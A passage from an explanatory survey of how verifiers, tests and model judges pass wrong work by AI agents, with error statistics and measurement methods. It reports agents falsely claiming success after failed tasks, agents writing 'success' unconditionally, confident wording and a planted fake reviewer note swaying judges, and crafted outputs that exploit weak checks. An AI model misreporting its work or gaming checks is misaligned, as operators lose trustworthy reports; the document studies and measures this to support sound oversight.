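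This second audit does cover false accepts. One of its categories is tests that check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete fixes pass. This was the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review. The true share may be higher, since neither review included a close look at the 445 tasks the filter hadn't flagged.

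*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every published leaderboard should have an audit trail. The trail would include audit results, any hidden requirements the tests assume, checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks, if one exists.

### Whether a maintainer would merge the change

A code change must do more than pass the tests to be accepted into a software project. METR measured the gap between passing and being acceptable by having four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 patches by five models. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and METR didn't tell them where any patch came from.

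The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%. After this adjustment, about half of the patches that had passed the tests would still not have been merged. The models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than their test pass rates, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

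The difference is large enough to change conclusions about what agents can do. One common measure of a model's ability is how long a task takes a human when the model succeeds at it half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR put this at about 50 minutes when the tests decided success and about eight minutes when the maintainers did, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

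Still, the half that maintainers turned down isn't an estimate of α, because it is a share of the work that the tests accepted. Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, but others worked and were rejected only for style or project conventions. Those working patches count as false completions only if the task was to produce a change that the project would accept, rather than just to fix a bug. METR also points out that the models had a single attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review, and that models newer than those in the study, which date from 2024 and 2025, might do better.

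Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark called FrontierCode around the maintainer's standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours per task writing criteria for their own projects. A patch scores zero if it fails any criterion that a maintainer would require for acceptance. These criteria can limit which files the agent changes, which addresses side effects. FrontierCode also runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there hasn't detected the bug. A language model adapts the official tests to the names the agent chose, so that solutions aren't rejected over a function's name.

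Before a task enters FrontierCode, its author tries to pass it with deliberately wrong work, then tries to write a valid solution that the criteria reject. Lu and colleagues say the benchmark's error rate is 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's, but their announcement applies that figure to false accepts in one place and to all misclassifications in another. Outsiders can't easily check either claim because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* rates that version of the benchmark "Not enough info".

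The latest version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), came out in October with 43% more criteria that can block a patch, many of them about thoroughness. For example, if the prompt points out a bug in one place and the same bug exists in similar code nearby, the agent has to fix both. Claude Opus 5.5, the leading model at the launch, fell from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5%, and Gemini 4 Argon fell from 47.5% to 26.3%. The tasks also became larger and more varied, so stricter grading explains only part of the drop.

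Cognition's experience also suggests caution about treating a maintainer's approval as proof that code is correct. While preparing version 2.0 of the benchmark, its reviewers often found overlooked edge cases in code projects had already merged, and in one case they found a security vulnerability. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution now differs from the change the project originally accepted.

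### Why program checks are still useful

Despite these faults, one advantage programs have over other verifiers is that they are repeatable. When Zhang and colleagues ran the tests for 140 SWE-bench Verified tasks three times, verdicts changed on only two tasks. The model judge in MCP-Atlas changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks when given the same input twice, even with its randomness setting at zero. Repeatable errors are also easier to study, because anyone who finds a wrong solution that passes can run it again and show others the result.

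People can also read a program and find the line responsible for a mistake. The researchers found the defects in Agents' Last Exam because they had the source code and could write solutions to exploit it. Once a developer adds the missing comparison, the verifier will catch that fault. A model judge has no such line to correct, and changing its instructions may alter its verdicts on unrelated cases.

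The third advantage, that a confident message can't change the verdict, holds only when the program looks at nothing but the final state. In one banking task from tau2-bench, the agent has to verify a customer's identity, which creates a record in the bank's database. Zhang and colleagues took a successful run and removed the step that created the record, leaving the conversation otherwise unchanged. A verifier written by OpenCode still passed the run, because it accepted either a database record or a conversation in which the agent asked for identity details and the customer gave them. The verifier written by Veritas required the record and rejected the run.

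In Veritas, if the state of the environment can show whether the agent has met a requirement, the verifier must judge by that state, whatever the transcript says. It uses the transcript only for what the state can't show, such as whether the agent looked up the customer's transactions before answering. If no available evidence can settle a requirement, the verifier has to list it as unchecked. Developers could apply the same rule to their own checks.

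## How model judges pass wrong work

Pipelines use a model judge when success is hard to check with a program, for example when an agent has to collect an answer from several web pages. The judge's prompt contains the task, some record of the agent's run and a question. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, the basic prompt contains a whole customer-service conversation, including the agent's database calls and their results, and the question "Did the agent successfully complete the user's task?" The judge answers true or false and gives a confidence between 0 and 1.

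### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript is weak evidence about the state of the world because the agent's choices determine what it contains. If the agent orders a refund and never checks the refund record, the transcript won't include the record's contents, and the judge has to guess whether the refund went through. The transcript also contains the agent's claim of success, which is what the judge is supposed to test.

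Screenshots can also omit evidence that a judge needs. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) classifies the mistakes of judges that assess phone agents. Some judges accepted a screen that merely resembled the right one, or overlooked a condition such as "cheapest". Others rejected correct work because the change, such as an item deleted from a database, wasn't visible on the screen.

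*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how a judge can seem to detect faults that don't appear in the text it receives. Mohammadi put faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk and gave a 14-billion-parameter judge only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. For four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, the judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs. But it received the same text for the correct runs, so it flagged those just as often. When the judge received every step and instructions to check each one, it flagged all of these faulty runs and none of the correct ones. These were single faults in a small scripted system, and real mistakes are probably harder to find.

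### How often failed agents claim success

Advani's study covers 9,876 runs on tau2-bench by agents from eight model families, of which 1,730 failed according to the benchmark. Advani calls a failed run a false success if the agent claimed to have completed the task. A pipeline that accepts such a claim records a false completion.

To label the failed runs, Advani searched each agent's last message for phrases that assert completion, such as "successfully" or "all set", and phrases that admit failure or hand over the task, such as "unable to process". A run was labeled a false success if the message contained only the first kind, an honest failure if it contained only the second, and ambiguous if it contained both or neither. A manual check of 200 labels confirmed 91.5% of them.

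This method doesn't compare the agent's claim with the database, so an agent that truthfully reports a refund but refunded the wrong item counts as a false success. That is still a false completion for the operator, but a judge can't detect it by looking for a missing refund.

| Setting | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
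| tau2-bench, retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| tau2-bench, telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| AppWorld, selected agents | 1,879 | 76% | 24% | excluded |

(The paper's text gives 48% for retail, but its counts imply 47%.)

False successes made up 36% of the failed tau2-bench runs but only 6% of all runs, because most runs succeeded. Their share of failed runs ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose written reasoning often contained arguments that an action must have worked instead of a check that it had.

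In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also check the state of the system, which may have discouraged false claims. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because telecom is the only such domain and produced just 15 false successes.

AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, allows a cleaner label because its agents write "success" or "fail" to a database field. Advani compared these entries with the results of the benchmark's own tests. Two of the four agent designs always wrote "success" when they finished, so Advani excluded them, along with runs that wrote nothing. In 1,425 of the remaining 1,879 failed runs, the agent had written "success". By the paper's counts, the other two designs reported success 2,014 times in total, so 71% of those reports were false. The agents used older models such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, and current agents may do much better.

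### What AUROC measures and how the judges scored

Advani then tested whether judges could tell false successes from real ones, using about 100 tau2-bench runs of each kind. Advani converted each verdict into a suspicion score, so "completed" with a confidence of 0.9 became 0.1, and "not completed" with the same confidence became 0.9.

An operator who uses such scores has to set a threshold above which the pipeline rejects a run. Raising the threshold increases α and reduces β. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate false successes from real ones across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen false success has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the scores do no better than chance. α still depends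 on the threshold, so AUROC alone doesn't determine it.

Advani tried five judges with five prompts, and gave three of the judges the benchmark's full task specification in a further test.

| What the judge received | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3-70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
| Last message removed | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
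| Checklist | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| Requests and tool records only | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
| Turn-by-turn instructions | 0.458 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
| Full transcript and specification | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.528 | not tested | not tested |

No combination exceeded 0.65, and many were close to chance. Advani concludes that the judges had enough information and failed to use it, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.632 with the specification and 0.640 without it. But the prompt behind the 0.640 score also left out the agent's last message. When the judges saw the full transcript, adding the specification raised Sonnet's score from 0.576 to 0.632 and GPT-4o's from 0.488 to 0.529. The sample is small enough that these gains could be due to chance, but they don't support the claim that the extra information was useless.

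The paper also reports that judges scored at most 0.54 on AppWorld. This score is weak evidence of how well they detect failure, because the test compared false successes with honest failures and included no successful runs. A perfect judge would have answered "not completed" every time and scored about 0.5.

### Do judges follow confident wording?

Advani made the same kind of comparison on tau2-bench, where it is more informative about the effect of wording, using judges' scores for false successes and honest failures. Every run had failed, so scores that tracked the outcome would have given an AUROC near 0.5. The AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30, which means the judges usually rated the false successes as more complete. For GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama, the average gap was between 0.27 and 0.36 on a 0-to-1 scale. Some of this gap may come from the agents' actions rather than their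 wording, since an agent that hands the customer to a human also leaves a record of the transfer.

In a smaller test of how wording affects judges, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the last messages of honest failures as confident reports of success and left the rest of each transcript unchanged. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs.

Removing the last message raised the AUROC of four of the five judges, but the best result was still only 0.640. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) randomly varied whether judges of coding patches saw the agent's final message, and found no average effect on false accepts for any of three judges. Judges of code may rely less on the agent's summary because they can read the patch itself.

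### Simple text classifiers

Advani also trained much simpler classifiers to spot false successes. They count words and word pairs, give more weight to those that are rare across runs, and learn from labelled runs which ones are associated with false success. On tau2-bench tasks not used in training, they reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 and took about a millisecond per check.

The labels came from phrases in the last message, so a classifier might be learning only those phrases. Advani hid the 30 most influential words and phrases, and the result barely changed, which suggests the classifiers also use other signs.

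The paper's comparison of catch rates is misleading. When each method flags 10% of runs for human review, the classifier catches 72% of false successes and the best judge catches only 13%. But the published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and about 45% of the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can catch only 22% of the false successes. The difference in AUROC doesn't depend on these proportions, so the classifier is still clearly better on this benchmark.

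The classifiers also scored 0.95 on AppWorld, but there they only had to separate agents that falsely claimed success from agents that admitted failure, which an operator can do by reading the status field.

A classifier trained on airline conversations and applied to retail ones, or the reverse, scored at most about 0.69. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought the score back to 0.83. When the classifier flagged 10% of runs, half of its alarms were false, and rewriting runs to sound confident changed its verdict on 10 of 50. Advani therefore recommends using such classifiers to choose which runs a person should review, and checking the state directly where the stakes are high.

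### Newer judges

Newer models do better on some tests, but they still pass wrong work. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges on 292 runs from AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent runs with expert labels. The reported differences imply an AUROC of about 0.92 for GPT-5.6 with reasoning and 0.93 for a Claude Opus model, but 18% of the runs that GPT-5.6 accepted were failures.

These scores aren't comparable with Advani's 0.65, because they cover every kind of failure. In AgentRewardBench as a whole, 707 runs exceeded their step limit and experts labelled 94% of them as failures, so a judge can recognise many failures without checking any claim of success. The expert labels are also uncertain. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), an expert re-examined 30 runs labelled "successful" and considered eight of them failures.

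A judge's α can also change when the agent changes. In Li's study of 35 versions of a coding agent, judges passed more of the patches that had failed SWE-bench Verified's tests when a more capable version had written them, even after accounting for differences between tasks. A second agent system showed the same pattern on the same tasks. An α measured on an older agent's work may therefore be too low for its successor's. Li also had three judges compare 20 pairs of successive versions. In eight of the 60 comparisons, the judge's verdicts indicated an improvement but the test results didn't establish one.

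### Judges that look for evidence

Rosset and colleagues built the Universal Verifier, a judge for agents that operate a web browser. It first writes a list of criteria from the task alone, because earlier versions that were also given the run tended to write criteria that the agent had already met. It then rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones. It scores the criteria once from the agent's actions alone and once with the screenshots, which override anything the agent claims. Another step checks for side effects, such as an item in the basket that the user didn't ask for.

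Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier, which uses GPT-5.2, with two earlier judges. WebVoyager's judge reads the screenshots and the agent's final answer, while WebJudge reads selected screenshots and the list of actions. The researchers tested each earlier judge with its original model and with GPT-5.2. Their own annotators labelled 140 runs, and annotators working for the company Browserbase labelled another 106.

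| Judge and model | α, own annotators | β, own annotators | α, Browserbase | β, Browserbase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

Giving the earlier judges a stronger model made them stricter, so α fell and β rose. The Universal Verifier has the lowest α on both sets of runs, but it rejects nearly a third of the successful runs, and its β on the Browserbase set is the highest of any judge. Its α of 8% on the Browserbase set is a better guide to new tasks than its 1% on the first set, because the researchers used the first set while developing it.

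The Browserbase annotators judged each run twice, before and after seeing the verifier's reasoning. The verifier had rejected 62% of the runs they first considered successful, but only 35% of those they still considered successful afterwards. The 31% in the table is much closer to the second figure. Of the 34 outcome judgements that changed, 31 went from success to failure. Some annotators may have deferred to the verifier, but others describe real mistakes they had missed. In one case, an agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the right filters but chose a car even though the results showed a cheaper one.

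The Universal Verifier can use only the screenshots recorded during the run. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the judge run its own checks in a copy of the environment as the agent left it. One model derives the requirements from the task and the initial state, without seeing the agent's account, so the agent can't narrow the goal. Other models propose checks, run them and review the results. An ordinary program then combines the results into a verdict, and it never counts a check that crashes or can't be run as a pass.

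Sun and colleagues tested this on 445 recorded runs of Terminal-Bench 2.1, five for each of 89 tasks. The verifier had to choose the best of the five runs, and its choice could affect the result only on the 36 tasks with both passing and failing runs. It chose correctly on 30 of those, while a judge that used the same model but read only the transcripts chose correctly on 24. The study reports no α or β for individual runs. It also counts a choice as correct if any run tied for first place passed the benchmark, so the 30 could include tasks where a failing run shared first place.

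In two of the six misses, the verifier passed a wrong run because it compared the work with data the agent itself had produced. In two others, it rejected the only correct run after reading one clause of the task too literally. In the last two, it couldn't run the decisive checks. A stronger model corrected some errors on other runs, but it still accepted an agent's repaired database as the standard for judging that same database.

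Running checks can also reveal errors in the reference. One agent's fast routine for calculating eigenvalues and eigenvectors passed the benchmark's tests, but the verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one for which the routine broke the condition stated in the task. Such checks are slow, however, taking tens of minutes to verify a run that took about three minutes to produce.

A judge can collect the right evidence and still give the wrong verdict. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) found in *Grounded but Not Immune* that a false note from a supposed expert reviewer could overturn up to 40% of correct verdicts by judges with tools, often after the judge had reached the right conclusion itself. A pipeline should therefore keep earlier verdicts out of the judge's prompt.

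### Catching errors without rejecting good work

A judge that rarely rejects correct work may also catch very few errors. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) describes a commercial agent that edits spreadsheets. After each edit, a separate program recalculates the workbook, and a small model trained for the purpose compares the new values with the task. The paper checked this verifier against the answer files for 397 tasks from a public benchmark. The verifier flagged 8 of the 40 wrong workbooks and none of the 357 correct ones, so α was 80% and β was zero.

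The verifier's verdict was right on 92% of tasks, but accepting every workbook would have been right on 90%. The agent repaired six of the eight workbooks the verifier flagged. If the system had reported the other two as stalls, 8.1% of the workbooks marked "done" would still have been wrong, compared with 10.1% without the verifier. These results come from the company that sells the agent. In a single further run, the model that made the edits also checked them, and the number of repaired workbooks fell from six to two.

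*PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) measured a stricter screen. PRIME is a system for checking records against an organisation's requirements, and a separate program lets the agent report only conclusions that its recorded checks support. Some checks require a model to judge a text, such as whether a clinical trial admits only adults, and one wrong judgement can make a false conclusion look supported. To reduce this risk, PRIME asks the same model again in a fresh session containing only the condition and the text, and records the judgement only if the two answers agree.

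In 240 tasks, the screen refused 19 of 25 wrong judgements and 46 of 262 correct ones. The share of tasks that ended in an unsupported conclusion fell from 4.6% to 0.8%. Most of the refusals were mistaken because most of the judgements were correct. But a refusal leaves the condition open, so PRIME can still report a weaker conclusion, and its average score for supported conclusions fell only from 57.5 to 55.1 out of 100.

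Khosravi and Huo also tested their own version of GLEAN, a method in which a judge rates a finished run against the requirements.

| Verifier | Wrong work passed (α) | Correct work rejected (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Dastidar's spreadsheet verifier | 32 of 40 (80%) | 0 of 357 (0%) |
| GLEAN, as adapted for PRIME's tasks | 69 of 128 (54%) | 27 of 338 (8%) |
| PRIME's second judgement | 6 of 25 (24%) | 46 of 262 (18%) |

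The rows come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Even within PRIME's experiment, α depended heavily on the material. The screen caught all 12 wrong judgements about clinical trials but only 7 of 13 about security advisories. Both remaining unsupported conclusions involved security advisories whose text used an unofficial name for a product.

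## Measuring a verifier's own error rate

To measure a verifier's error rates, a tester runs it on outputs already known to be right or wrong. The tester first decides what counts as correct, based on the user's goal and not the verifier's code. The tester then collects both correct and wrong outputs and labels each one without consulting the verifier. After labeling, the tester runs the unmodified verifier and compares its verdicts with the labels. α is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, and β is the share of correct outputs that it rejects.

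In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this procedure to test verifiers that language models wrote for 222 agent tasks. They prepared 4,993 outputs and labelled them from the task requirements before running any verifier. The correct outputs include 1,344 variants of the reference solutions, because a verifier can accept the expected solution and still reject other valid ones. The 3,427 wrong outputs include ordinary mistakes and 798 deliberate attempts to exploit weak checks.

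Yin and colleagues then looked for errors in their own labels. They ran each benchmark's official verifier on the outputs and resolved every disagreement with the labels by checking the task requirements. They also confirmed that the outputs for each task would expose a verifier that accepts everything, one that rejects everything and one that accepts only the reference solution. Finally, they disabled or altered individual checks in the official verifier and required at least one verdict to change each time, because otherwise the test set couldn't reveal that a check was missing or altered.

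The results from Yin and colleagues show why a tester has to report both rates. Depending on the model, the verifiers accepted 4% to 21% of the wrong outputs and rejected 30% to 79% of the correct ones. In the records the researchers analysed in detail, about nine in ten false rejections came from verifiers that had rejected every output for their task. Such a verifier has an α of zero on that task but is useless, because it also rejects every correct output.

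A single accuracy figure can also hide a high α. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), model judges assessed feedback on students' faulty programs. They recognised more than 96% of the valid outputs but fewer than 25% of the invalid ones, so their α was above 75%. If 90% of outputs are valid, a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% is still right 89% of the time.

Sometimes a verifier crashes or runs out of time. Yin and colleagues keep these cases in the denominator and give the verifier no credit, so their figures count failures to reject and failures to accept, whatever the cause. A tester could also report missing verdicts separately. Dropping these cases is risky because they may be the ones the verifier handles worst.

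### Why checking rejected work is not enough

Operators have a reason to review rejected work first, because a rejection holds up a task. Suppose an expert reviews the eight refund requests that the shop's verifier rejected and finds that the agent handled two correctly and six wrongly, so a quarter of the rejections were mistakes. Any false accepts are among the 92 requests that passed, which the expert hasn't seen. If x of those are wrong, α is x/(x + 6), which is 0% if x is 0, 40% if x is 4, and 90% if x is 54. The expert's findings would be the same in all three cases.

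If the rates were calculated from the reviewed requests alone, α would be zero, because none of the six wrong outputs passed, and β would be 100%, because the verifier rejected both correct ones. Medical researchers call the resulting bias partial verification bias. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains that it makes a test look better at detecting disease than it is. For a verifier, this means that α looks lower than it is.

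*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* uses prostate cancer as an example of this bias. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose blood test is above a threshold, so they have little information about cancer in the others. Statisticians have developed corrections, but these were inadequate in the paper's simulations when the test missed few cases. A good verifier also misses few failures, so the tester needs to check a random sample of accepted work instead of relying on a correction.

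Developers may also investigate a surprising rejection more readily than a pass. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which describes a benchmark for reviving old software, reports 28 verifier defects, of which 24 rejected correct work and two passed wrong work. Selective investigation may partly explain this imbalance. The developers had first blamed the model in all but one case.

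Even when a tester samples both accepted and rejected work, the denominators need care. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes an audit of verifiers for mathematical counterexamples. It confirmed 99 of 101 accepted outputs as valid and 74 of 76 rejected outputs as invalid, and reports a "false-accept rate" of 2.0%. This is the share of accepted outputs that were wrong, not α. To obtain α, the tester must also know p, the share of all outputs that the verifier accepts. If a share a of the accepted outputs and a share r of the rejected outputs are wrong, then

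α = ap / (ap + r(1 − p)).

With the audit's figures, α is about 2% if the verifier accepts 50% of all outputs, but about 15% if it accepts 90%.

### Where the test cases come from

Real outputs labelled by people are the most representative test cases, because they contain the mistakes that agents make. But a good agent makes few mistakes. If it fails on 5% of tasks, people have to label about 2,000 outputs to find 100 wrong ones.

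People also disagree about what counts as done. Rosset and colleagues define success by whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, so they had to decide which errors such a user would forgive. Their rules allow rounding $5.95 to $6 but not buying a warranty that nobody requested. They judged their verifier by whether it agreed with people as often as people agreed with each other. In AgentRewardBench, the collection of labelled web-agent runs, human annotators agreed with each other 89.3% of the time.

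Occasional labelling errors can greatly inflate the measured α when the true α is low. Suppose an agent gets 950 of 1,000 tasks right, and reviewers mistakenly label 2% of the correct outputs as wrong. The outputs labelled wrong then include 19 correct ones along with the 50 that are wrong. A perfect verifier would pass those 19, so its measured α would be 19/69, or 28%. A second, independent review is therefore especially valuable for outputs that the first reviewer rejected and the verifier passed.

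Testers can produce many wrong outputs with little effort by adding deliberate faults, called seeded faults, to correct work. The type of change usually determines the label, so nobody has to judge each output from scratch. But some changes are harmless. If Zhang and colleagues had counted their harmless changes to Terminal-Bench solutions as faults, they would have estimated α for the benchmark's tests at 33% instead of about 10%.

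The tester must use the specification to decide which changes are harmless. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) excludes an altered program if neither the benchmark's visible tests nor its hidden ones detect the change. This is better than letting the verifier under study decide, but it also excludes programs with real faults that those tests miss.

A label can also be correct about the planted error without covering the rest of the output. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested judges on answers that either repeated a planted false claim or avoided it. Judges sometimes flagged answers that had avoided the claim. Human reviewers checked 25 of these apparent false alarms and confirmed none. They found other real errors in 22, wrong labels in two, and one unclear case.

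Even with correct labels, seeded faults may differ from an agent's own mistakes. Doctors face a similar problem when they evaluate a test only on patients who had surgery. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* points out that such patients aren't representative and that a test's detection rate can change with the mix of cases. Similarly, a verifier may catch every missing file and still pass most subtle errors, so its α depends on the proportion of each kind of error.

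The remaining source is counterexamples, outputs that someone designs to test a verifier after studying it. In Zhang and colleagues' audit of Agents' Last Exam, the language model also identified the points where each verifier's verdict changes. For each point, it wrote a wrong output just beyond it and a correct one just inside it. The researchers had tried this method on one sound verifier and one with a planted defect. The model reported no problems in the first and found the defect in the second.

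Counterexamples and seeded faults are best for finding defects. A successful counterexample proves that a defect exists and helps a developer repair it, but the share of counterexamples that pass isn't an estimate of α, because their author chose them to exploit suspected weaknesses. A random sample of real outputs is a better basis for estimating how often the verifier errs in use.

### What a count of zero supports

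Suppose a verifier passes none of n wrong outputs. If its true false accept rate is α, it rejects each one with probability 1 − α. If the verdicts are independent, it rejects all n with probability (1 − α)^n. The upper confidence bound at 95% is the value of α that makes this probability 5%, since any higher rate would produce a zero even less often. Solving (1 − α)^n = 0.05 gives

α = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

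For large n, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

The Wilson interval also works when some wrong outputs pass. It contains every rate α that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, where the standard error is √(α(1 − α)/n). If the observed share is zero, the condition becomes α ≤ 1.96√(α(1 − α)/n), which gives an upper limit of 3.84/(n + 3.84). The simpler textbook interval calculates the standard error from the observed share instead, so a share of zero gives a standard error of zero and an interval with no width, which wrongly implies that the true rate is known exactly.

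| Wrong outputs tested, none passed | 1 − 0.05^(1/n) | 3/n | Wilson upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30.0% | 27.8% |
| 38 | 7.6% | 7.9% | 9.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| 209 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The Wilson limit is higher than the exact zero-count bound mainly because the two-sided Wilson interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the exact bound allows the full 5% at the upper end. Either is acceptable if the tester says which one was used.

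Only wrong outputs count towards n. An earlier version of *Bounded Loops* calculated its bound on α from all 271 altered files, although 62 of them were still correct. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore reported a bound of 1.4% instead of 1.8% until an outside reviewer noticed the mistake.

These formulas also assume that the tester fixes n in advance. Testers who keep adding cases and stop when the bound looks good need a confidence sequence, a type of interval that stays valid however often they check the results. Bhardwaj and colleagues calculated one whose upper limit was about three times that of a comparable fixed-sample interval.

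### From zero in 209 to 14 in 60

The theorem about "done" doesn't show how often a gate is right, so Bhardwaj and colleagues measured this separately for the gates in a catalogue of 69 task loops, which cover work such as contracts, accounts, clinical notes and software. In each loop, an agent gets a written requirement, a limited number of attempts and a file with a known defect, and a gate checks the result. The gates are ordinary programs, not model judges.

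The test began with files that an agent had repaired and the gate had accepted. A program then deleted their contents or replaced them with blank space or filler text, producing 171 wrong outputs. It also made 62 harmless changes to measure β. The type of change determined whether each output was labeled correct or wrong before any gate ran.

An automatic test inspects the program that generates the faults, to keep the gates from influencing them. The test fails if that program loads a gate, reads a gate's source code, treats a particular loop differently or starts another program. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't remove what they remember about their own gates.

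Mechanical changes to one file can't test requirements that connect several files, such as a rule that every software module must have a test that uses it. Five AI agents therefore wrote another 38 faults for ten of the loops, and each fault had to follow the wording of the requirement while defeating its purpose. The agents saw the task's instructions, its description and the finished file, but not the gate's code. Their faults revealed 16 gate defects, four of them in the loop with the module-test rule.

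The researchers found 47 defects in gates that had already passed review and shipped. In 34 cases, a gate passed wrong work, including 14 where it still did so after a partial repair. In two cases, a gate rejected correct work, and in the other 11, a gate reported that it couldn't evaluate work it should have rejected.

The measurement itself had flaws that made the gates look better. At first, the test program could run only one kind of gate, so 24 loops with other kinds disappeared from the results without appearing as errors or exclusions. A safeguard against unjustified exclusions overlooked the same loops. Repairing the test program raised the number of loops covered from 34 to 57. (The paper lists 11 deliberate exclusions, although 57 is 12 fewer than 69.)

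With those loops included, 84 of the 233 mechanically altered files received the verdict "could not judge", because 24 gates gave this verdict for empty or malformed files that they should have rejected. The researchers had left these cases out of the denominator, so the rate for the remaining files looked perfect.

After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired the gates, none of the 209 wrong outputs passed. But they had used the same outputs to find what needed repairing, so the zero, which they call "saturation, not quality", shows that this set could reveal no more defects in the gates.

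Many of the 209 faults were also alike. The 171 mechanical faults comprised three for each of 57 loops, and all three removed the entire contents. A gate that rejects an empty file will probably reject a blank one too. If the three verdicts for each loop always agreed, there would be only 57 independent trials, and the Wilson limit for the mechanical faults would rise from 2.2% to 6.3%.

The researchers froze the gates and tested them on new faults that keep a file's structure but remove its substance, such as a form with every field present but blank or a document with headings and no text. They recorded the results before repairing anything.

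| | Faults used during repair | New faults, gates frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs passed | 0 of 209 | 14 of 60 |
| α, with Wilson interval | 0% (0% to 1.8%) | 23.3% (14.4% to 35.4%) |
| Correct outputs rejected | 0 of 62 | 0 of 35 |
| Wilson upper limit for β | 5.8% | 9.9% |

The new test first appeared to show 21 false accepts among 67 wrong outputs. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared all 21 with the written requirements and found that seven were correct. One of the seven had emptied the tests, which met the requirement that tests contain no fixed waiting times. Removing the seven from both counts left 14 false accepts among 60 wrong outputs, or 23.3%. They don't report a similar review of the 46 outputs that the gates rejected. If some of those were correct too, the true α for these faults is above 23.3%, because the denominator is too large, and some false rejects have gone uncounted.

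Three of the 14 false accepts came from an incomplete repair. The researchers had earlier corrected a gate for operating manuals that accepted the required headings with no text beneath them, but they had not corrected the same flaw in three gates for legal documents. A data-processing agreement therefore passed with all its clause headings but no text under them. The original faults couldn't reveal this flaw because they removed the headings along with the text.

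The 23.3% covers a single family of faults, and agents may rarely make mistakes of that kind, so it isn't the gates' general error rate either. It also averages over 54 loops with only about one fault each, which makes it a poor estimate of any particular gate's error rate.

*Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (Li, Shi et al., 2026) reports the same pattern on a smaller scale. Agents write programs to reproduce existing scientific software, and a verifier compares the outputs of the two. After the researchers adjusted the verifier based on stress tests, it passed none of 28,808 wrong outputs, which would imply an α of at most about 0.01%. They then froze it and created new kinds of faults for 100 other tasks. It passed 3 of 800 faulty outputs, or 0.38%.

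Two people also labelled 200 of the new cases without seeing the verifier's verdicts. Against their agreed labels, the verifier passed 2 of 100 wrong outputs and rejected 2 of 100 correct ones. The difference between 0.38% and 2% could be due to chance, since the Wilson intervals overlap. But both estimates are far above the bound from the stress tests, even though those tests used a much larger sample.

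### Checks that missing work can satisfy

Bhardwaj and colleagues trace most of the false accepts to vacuous checks, like the one that passed an account book with no transactions. A check that every item meets some condition passes automatically when the list is empty. Reviewers can easily miss the problem because each condition is sensible on its own.

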